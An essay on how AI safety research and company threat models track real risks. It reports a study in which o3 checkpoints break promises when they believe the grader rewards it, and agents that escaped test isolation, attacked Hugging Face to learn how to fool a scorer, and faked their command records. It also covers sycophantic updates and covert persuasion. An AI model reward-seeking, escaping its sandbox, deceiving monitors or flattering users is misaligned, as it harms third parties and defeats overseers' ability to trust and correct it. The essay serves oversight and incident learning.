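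Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because social bias has had them for years, yet research on racial harm is rare where most safety papers appear. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four major machine learning conferences. Across all the venues it examined, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. The sharpest rise was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

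Safety and ethics researchers also seem to have little contact. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to sort 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 papers (9.5 percent) used keywords from both sets. The method may exaggerate the separation, because two people can study the same harm in different words. Still, a bias benchmark won't attract many safety researchers if their colleagues think bias belongs to another field.

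### From goal-directed agents to language models

Before about 2020, the most influential threat model in AI safety was an agent with a fixed goal, best known from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In this model, almost any goal would give a very capable AI reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal while off. Programmers would find it extremely hard to write down a goal that included everything people cared about. An AI that understood its situation might also behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

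*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, finds that the number of publications has grown since 2016. The most distinctive words in their titles and abstracts include "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore". Many of the papers study how a program can learn by reinforcement learning without causing damage while it learns. In this method, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. This focus suited the most impressive systems of the time, which learned games this way.

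Language models learned mainly by predicting the next word in text that people had written, and they had no obvious goal outside the conversation. Someone could ask for help in ordinary English and get roughly what they meant, although nobody had written human values into the program. This was evidence against the idea that specifying what people want would be the main obstacle. It was much weaker evidence against the idea that an AI could understand what people want and still do something else, because the early chatbots had little opportunity to pursue anything. Much research moved to the faults that chatbots plainly had, such as inventing facts or giving in to users who tricked them.

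Companies then began training language models with large-scale reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving mathematics problems or writing code that passed tests. This revived part of the older argument. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* wrote that training that rewards outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another reader replied that this depends on the reward, since developers could also reward a model for reaching a result by acceptable means.

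### Measuring reward-seeking

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published a way to tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

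Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. They trained the copies on documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test and behave differently.

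The researchers did this with checkpoints, saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9 percent. That fall suggests that the model would be honest mainly if it thought honesty would benefit it.

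Højmark and colleagues ran a test that helps check whether later versions simply absorb documents better. They invented preferences about coding style, such as using double quotation marks, and assigned them to different authorities. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. When neither authority was a grader, the results changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected both comparisons.

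The study is strong evidence about one training run, but it is less clear how far it extends to the models people use, because those also go through safety training. Schoen, a co-author of the study, has argued in an online exchange that when released models behave better, safety training is the reason, and that their earlier versions would look much like o3's. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's released GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will like, but this is one user's impression, not a measurement.

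In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), someone who posts as vigji tried to replicate the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have a visible effect of this kind.

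### Why training might favor it

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. For a language model, "reproductive success" is how much training raises the probability of an answer.

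Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a round of training gives those answers a weight of 1.5 and all others a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.045, so the share of these answers rises by 0.045/1.05, or about 4 percentage points, to 14 percent. After ten such rounds it would be above 86 percent.

Rewarding success can reinforce traits that didn't cause it. If a model's most careful answers happened to be the most flattering, rewarding care would increase flattery too. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and their equation closely matched the changes they measured in real language models.

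On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

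As a simplified example, suppose training lasts 100 rounds. Each environment has a trick that works only there and becomes 20 percent more common with every round in that environment. Reasoning about the grader becomes only 5 percent more common per round, but it does so in every environment. If all 100 rounds use one environment, the trick grows far more than reasoning about the grader. If every round uses a different environment, each trick grows by 20 percent once, while reasoning about the grader grows about 130-fold. It would overtake any single trick even if it had started out 100 times rarer.

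All this assumes that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next. A reader's assessment of *Physics of RL* makes the same qualification. If nothing carries over, a variety of environments gives no advantage to reasoning about the grader.

The traits that matter may also not come mainly from reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They found that Gemini mostly inherited two odd behaviors, confusion about dates and blackmail in an artificial scenario, from the model that wrote the examples. Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits as well as bad ones. OpenAI reports evidence that rewarding honesty, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic conversations can improve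 a model's behavior more broadly.

Several influences on agendas are visible in this episode. Theorists had described reward-seekers by 2023, but measuring them in o3 required OpenAI's unreleased checkpoints. Once a measurement existed, vigji could try to repeat it as a project on ARENA, a training course. By December 2026 groups at Apollo Research, Cambridge and Geodesic, in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, were working on the mathematics of how training changes a model's traits. They did not necessarily share a view of the danger. Van der Weij's co-authors included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but the paper's announcement attributes its research agenda only to the Apollo authors.

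### Wrong, or early?

The absence of a predicted harm shows that a threat model is wrong only if the condition the harm depends on has been met. Until then, the threat model is early. The older theory predicted harm from capable systems that had learned by being rewarded for results. The chatbots of 2022 had learned mostly by imitation, with some training on which replies people preferred, so their good behavior was only weak evidence against the theory. The models of 2026 come much closer to meeting the condition, so their behavior should count for more.

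By that test, the older theory anticipated some of what happened but was wrong about the rest. The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty, then broke its promise. Bostrom's readers would recognize an AI that understands what people want but acts on something else. But the result also counts against the belief that the hard part would be getting an AI to understand what people want.

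The revived concern is also narrower than the older theory. A reward-seeker cares about approval, perhaps only on tasks that resemble its training, while the older theory concerned an agent with lasting plans for the world. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The second is much closer to the original fear, but they can't tell with their method which kind they found. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

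Defenders of a threat model can always say that the condition isn't fully met yet. Someone who believes in reward-seeking could attribute the Olmo result to too little reinforcement learning. That may be true, but the explanation would be more convincing if they had said beforehand how much was enough.

The early work was of some use. In 2022 researchers showed that a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a level could learn to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Højmark and colleagues use this as an example of a system doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and they looked for the same behavior in o3.

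### Important problems and tractable ones

Critics say that AI safety researchers study what they can measure and publish, and leave the problems most likely to cause a disaster unstudied because nobody knows how to begin. The usual reply is that working on easy problems produces the tools and trained people needed to solve the hard ones. Both claims are plausible, and two studies from August 2026 give some evidence about each.

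In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. They chose ten widely studied failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and social bias, all of which already had public benchmarks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

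Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score rewarded improvement on all of them, so neglecting one could ruin the score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They then tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in open-ended conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods helped on all ten unseen benchmarks and in almost all the conversations.

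For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. An agent also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

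The choice of problems supports the critics. The agents needed a benchmark to have something to improve, and Chen and colleagues say that failures too new or rare to have a benchmark are among the main gaps in their approach. The names of the failures can also mislead. In this study, "deception" means that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. That is worth fixing, but it is a much easier problem than a capable model that deceives its overseers for months.

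The agents also favored well-known approaches. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a well-known paper. When the researchers required more novelty, the resulting method did much better on power seeking in conversations but worse on sycophancy. People might not have been more original, since an AI judge rated human ideas slightly less novel than those the agents produced without this requirement. If agents take over much of this work, they could explore the existing agenda very thoroughly without extending it.

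Some evidence also supports the reply about tools. Methods the agents developed on small models worked on larger ones. In another test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached 65 percent on a behavioral audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a proper evaluation. If someone builds it and it works, that would be the best evidence yet that tractable research leads to harder research.

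Reward-seeking is the most serious problem for this optimism. A model that seeks graders' approval should do very well on alignment benchmarks, and training against a benchmark might teach it only what graders reward in one more situation. The unseen benchmarks and open-ended audits make crude cheating less likely, but they are graders too. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

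*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, is about what happens when no benchmark can settle the question. They worry less about automated research failing to find a solution, which people would at least know about, than about research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align.

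### Who can tell which problem is important?

Criticizing researchers for neglecting important problems assumes that somebody can identify those problems. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models and people judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

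At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers agreed on those pairs 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

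The models judged less well than the experts, but the experts' 77 percent comes from a set built to contain the clearest cases. Anthropic explains that the team looked for cases where people agree because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out most of the disagreements that make choosing an agenda difficult, so even a study of research judgment had to begin with the part that is easiest to measure.

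The low initial agreement may partly reflect haste. A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Many of the proposals may also have been about equally good. But if experienced researchers often can't agree on which project is better, it makes sense that they would choose one whose progress they can at least measure.

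Fellows in Anthropic's program wrote the proposals used as starting points, and the ten judges came from MATS, a training program, and Constellation, a research center. A model that learned to match the judges' preferences perfectly would therefore reflect the taste of one community. If funders or companies used it to choose projects, it could make that community's agenda harder to change.

### The same danger with a different actor

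Most of these studies focus on what a model might do and say little about who would use it. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024), who was a researcher at OpenAI, argued that considering who uses a model can completely change the conclusion. He observed that people usually discuss biological weapons as a terrorist threat, so they worry about companies releasing models that anyone can download and modify. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state would have powerful AI whether or not companies released it openly, while open models could help everyone else prepare defenses. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore want more open models.

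The reversal depends on open models helping defenders more than they help small groups of attackers, which nobody has established. Both threats could also be real, and a government would then have to weigh them against each other. But Ngo is right that "AI could help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague to support a policy. Anthropic's safeguards make sense against the small, poorly funded attackers in its threat model, but they would do much less against a government with its own models.

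Ngo also wants to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He proposes looking for "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs trying to take power illegitimately, whether people or AIs are in charge. Much of the technical work is similar in either case. For example, detecting a model that will suddenly turn on its developers resembles detecting one in which an attacker has hidden a trigger.

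The overlap is weaker for research on obedience. Making a model reliably follow its owner's instructions is a large part of the solution if the danger is a model with its own aims, but it makes the danger worse if the threat is an owner who wants to take power illegally. Some AI safety researchers conclude that no technical advance is safe in itself, and that anyone working on one needs a social model, an account of who will use the results and for what. For example, better tools for understanding models could help developers find hidden faults, or help them build stronger models sooner.

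Others answer that a researcher can't forecast all this and doesn't have to. If uncontrollable models are much more likely to cause a disaster than controllable models that people misuse, work on obedience is worth doing even without knowing who will use it. This position is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about how the people who control the strongest models will behave, and technical research provides little evidence about that.

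## How AI companies and researchers could notice a wrong threat model early

Real incidents provide some of the evidence about people and organizations that technical research can't. Several incidents since 2025 have tested AI companies' stated threat models. The companies had usually named the danger in general terms, but had often misjudged how it would arise or given it too little weight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

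In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The AI agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

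OpenAI's safety framework already tracked cyberattack, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. But OpenAI had prepared mainly for people misusing a released model. Its strongest safeguards were on its public products and missing from its internal tests, even though the product version of a model was less likely to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software can make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test.

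OpenAI had also given the internal route too little weight. It monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It stopped the intrusion on its own, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19 over activity in its own systems, and the company connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it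 had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's timeline gives its alarm a larger role, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days earlier.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. This was the most important clue, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the damaged system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

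Hugging Face ran into a different faulty assumption while investigating the attack. It asked commercial AI models to analyze the attackers' commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack, so it had to use an open model on its own computers. The safeguards were based on a threat model in which anyone who submits attack code is an attacker, so they also hindered a victim investigating an attack.

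California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major lab has identified the problem, the hack is harder to describe as unforeseeable, even if OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair.

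The scale of the attack was harder to foresee than the danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, began work after OpenAI's first announcement but still expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five such mistakes, including underestimating how much the agents would help one another. If a specialist who already knew about the attack could be this wrong, we could hardly expect a planner in 2025 to get the details right. But OpenAI could have monitored the tests without knowing those details.

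### Cyberattacks and cryptography

OpenAI warned in August 2026 that human attackers would soon use groups of agents too. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The center thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

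Most AI companies had listed this threat and were roughly right about how it would arise. But many attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access from resellers, so a leading company that makes its own chatbot refuse such requests may still affect only part of the problem. Government agencies and security firms were well placed to notice the rise in attacks because they see them whichever model the attackers use.

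AI models also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On November 30 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the math problems that lattice cryptography relies on. Lattice cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break current American standards. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported other findings to the government and restricted access to them.

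The companies' frameworks cover this danger only loosely. Their cyber thresholds mostly describe a model that breaks into computer systems or helps someone do so. Here the hazard was knowledge that existed before any attacker was involved. The companies noticed it first because their own models had made the discoveries. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the companies gave the threat enough weight, because the most sensitive findings are unpublished.

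### The sycophancy that OpenAI missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why nobody stopped the release.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the risk had almost no weight in the decision to release this update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas this update could harm people who had come for ordinary advice.

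A few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the numbers looked good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI had also just begun using thumbs-up ratings from users as a reward in training, which it thinks contributed to the fault. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval. The testers' vague unease was better evidence than the trial because they were judging the model's behavior instead of enjoying it.

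OpenAI may have had clearer warnings than that. The plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 claim that it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). OpenAI's own account doesn't include a warning that definite.

### Persuasion

No single incident has shown whether AI companies should worry about persuasion, and two large sets of experiments from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

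In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people competed to change strangers' minds in written conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

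The AI model's advantage also held for donations. People who talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who'd had an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers, who had worked for a firm that used to collect for the charity, raised only 7 pence more than the unrelated conversation did.

The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write at a debater's speed and length, it did no better than debaters coached on its methods. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

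Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion instead. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked, and after four weeks secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

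If opinions follow a bell curve, the hidden campaign would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and the open conversation would move the same person to the 64th. The hidden campaign's effect is about as large as it would be if roughly one participant in ten had a full persuasive conversation and the rest had none. This is similar to the study's explanation that people rarely get into such conversations by themselves.

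The two results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive a model is once someone has agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Velez and colleagues measured how often a hidden persuader gets the chance to persuade someone. A threat model for mass persuasion depends on both steps and on the effect lasting. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

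A company deciding today would have good reason to give little weight to a chatbot secretly steering its users' politics. It would have less reason to dismiss a campaign that openly messages millions of voters just before an election, because such a campaign starts the conversations itself and doesn't need the effect to last a year. Neither study tests whether a model could persuade its own overseers to trust it, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework and Google DeepMind added it, and each could cite part of this evidence to support its decision. Both would learn more by treating secret steering, open campaigns and persuasion of overseers as separate threats.

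### Reporting incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to log every case of serious misbehavior by their agents and find out what caused the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to carry out those investigations, or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents at all the major companies.

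An incident log is most useful for checking a threat model if each entry records what the company believed beforehand. Staff would note whether the threat was on the company's list, whether it came by the expected route, and who noticed it first. The log should also include near misses. In May, an agent left a note for other agents. This harmed nobody, so a log that recorded only damage would have omitted it.

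Outsiders can't learn much from logs that stay inside a company. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Even if the other incidents were minor, nobody outside the company can tell whether they followed the same pattern. OpenAI says it has been open since the attack and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

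Victims can report as well, and they have less reason to play an incident down. Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later the companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. With a shared channel for technical evidence, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

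Compulsory reporting also makes it possible to count incidents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Nobody can tell from the count how many of the attackers used AI, but an increase to about eight times the earlier rate is a good reason to find out.

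### Studying how people use AI

Companies can also read samples of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, to find harms that nobody thought to test for. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

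A company that looked only at the average would probably have decided the problem was small. Breaking the figure down by subject shows where people might be getting bad advice, and few planners would have guessed that spirituality was one of those subjects. But Anthropic used an automatic classifier for sycophancy, so someone had already decided that sycophancy mattered. To find a harm nobody has named yet, people have to read some conversations without a checklist and ask what seems wrong, much as OpenAI's testers did.

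This method would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, because no customer was involved. A company needs to read samples of its agents' internal work in the same open-ended way.

### Outside review

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents could already produce the answers to their test, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Hugging Face had thought the agents were after the answers.

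If the agents wanted answers, the company could hide the answers better. But that would do little if the agents wanted to deceive whatever was checking them, and the company should then worry about whether it can trust its own records. The investigators found small-scale faking in about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed, where an agent seemed to run one command but ran another. According to Cotra, they discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records on the second-to-last day of the review, so a review two days shorter might have missed one of its most important findings.

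OpenAI asked the investigators to review only events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings in May, most of the training, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they took no payment.

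A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The comparison is a good one, because a company that chooses the dates of a review has already decided where the cause is likely to be, and a reviewer should be free to question that. Even so, this limited review revealed more about the agents' motives than outsiders could have learned from press statements.

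### Forecasts written down in advance

People who warn vaguely about many dangers can claim to have predicted most incidents. Hugging Face was right that the industry had forecast attacks by AI agents, but that forecast did not lead OpenAI to monitor its tests. A forecast is more useful if it includes a date, a probability and an event that people can recognize.

Cotra's essay contains a prediction that partly meets this standard. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months, by the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company that continued without permission. The prediction is hard to score, because agents might have this ability without using it, and a successful hidden operation would by definition go unnoticed.

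A company could avoid this by forecasting its own failures. For example, its safety staff could each write down the chance that, in the next year, an outsider will discover an attack by the company's agents before the company does. If most write 1 percent and such a discovery happens, they have good reason to doubt their view of that threat. If one person wrote 20 percent, the company should find out what that person knew. Staff would have to record their forecasts privately at first, so that nobody adjusts a number to suit the chief executive.

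### Three sample signposts

The three signposts below are illustrations. The numbers in them are judgments, and a company might reasonably choose others.

| Assumption | Signpost | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in internal tests stay within the limits the company sets. | An agent that should be isolated exchanges messages with another agent or reaches the internet, even once. | Stop that kind of test the same day. Resume only when the head of security and the team responsible for the threat list both agree. |
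| Chatbots change few political views in ordinary use. | An independent experiment with at least 3,000 people in ordinary use finds a shift of 0.1 standard deviations or more, still measurable after three months. | Set a threshold for persuasion and test for it before the next major release. |
| People who ask for personal advice usually get an honest answer. | In a monthly random sample, more than 20 percent of conversations on any common subject are sycophantic. | Block the next update until the rate on that subject falls below 20 percent. |

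The first signpost would have appeared in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The second has not appeared, because the covert experiment found an effect about a third of the required size. The third would already have appeared in Anthropic's figures if relationships and spirituality count as common subjects. Signposts are no use if they never appear or if they appear every week, so a company should test them on past data before adopting them.

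OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Israeli officers had no such rule on the night before the Hamas attack. OpenAI's rule stops a dangerous test, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether the threat model behind the test was wrong. The first signpost in the table covers both the pause and this question by involving the people who maintain the list.

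Faked records are a particular problem for signposts about AI agents. A company that checks an agent's own transcript for forbidden messages may be relying on a record the agent can alter. Records from systems that the agents can't access would be safer.

### How much should a few incidents change the estimate?

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its threat list covers 90 percent of serious incidents, and a 20 percent chance that the list covers only half. Then five serious incidents happen, and three of them involve threats that aren't on the list.

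If the list is good, each incident has a 10 percent chance of falling outside it. There are ten ways to pick three of the five incidents, so the chance that exactly three fall outside the list is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. If the list is poor, each incident has a 50 percent chance of falling outside it, and the chance of exactly three doing so is 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 31 percent.

The company then multiplies each chance by how likely it thought that case was at the start. This gives 0.8 × 0.0081 = 0.0065 for the good list and 0.2 × 0.3125 = 0.0625 for the poor list. The good list's share of the total is 0.0065/0.069, so the three surprises have reduced the company's confidence in its list from 80 percent to about 9 percent.

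Fewer surprises would have a very different effect.

| Incidents outside the list, out of five | Chance that the list is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 9% |

If one incident in five surprises the company, it should become slightly more confident in its list of threats, because even a good list occasionally misses something and a poor one would usually have missed more.

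The calculation assumes that the company hears about a representative sample of incidents. Suppose every incident outside the list becomes public, because the press reports surprises, but only one in five of the expected kind does. With a good list, the share of public incidents that fall outside it would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 percent, instead of 10 percent. With a poor list, it would be 83 percent. Three surprises in five public incidents would then be about equally likely with either list, so confidence in the list would end at 82 percent, almost where it started.

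Selective reporting can also work the other way. If companies hide half of the incidents that their lists failed to cover and publish all the others, then three public surprises lower confidence even further, to about 3 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the direction of the bias, which outsiders don't know for the incidents OpenAI is said to have left unpublished.

The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent. If all three surprises came from the same model in the same badly isolated test, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Counting them as one incident leaves three incidents in total, one of them outside the list, and confidence drops only to 72 percent. OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control may be linked in this way. The attack on Hugging Face and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were certainly linked, because agents in the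 second attack used material left over from earlier activity.

Real incidents are also harder to classify than invented ones. OpenAI's list included cyberattacks, so under a loose standard it covered the Hugging Face attack, but a stricter standard would count the attack as a miss because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Each company should decide before the next incident which standard it will use, since almost any list looks good if a broad category counts as a match.

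### When to leave the list alone

Even a perfect record of incidents would provide little evidence about the rarest threats, just as a run of uneventful releases is weak evidence that a company's models are safe. For these threats, a company has to rely on near misses and on separate tests of the steps that would lead to harm, as in the persuasion experiments.

Common incidents may also be a poor guide to rare ones. Sycophancy harmed people, but it was not the kind of sudden disaster that safety frameworks were written for. OpenAI could have handled it badly and still have had a sensible plan for biological weapons risks. A company that counts both kinds of incident together may change the wrong plan.

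A company can also change its plans too often. After July, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and alignment. This was a sensible response to a serious attack, but it took those people away from other work. A company that reorganized after every surprise would always be preparing for the last one, and it might let older defenses weaken, as Kuo found overstretched armed forces did.

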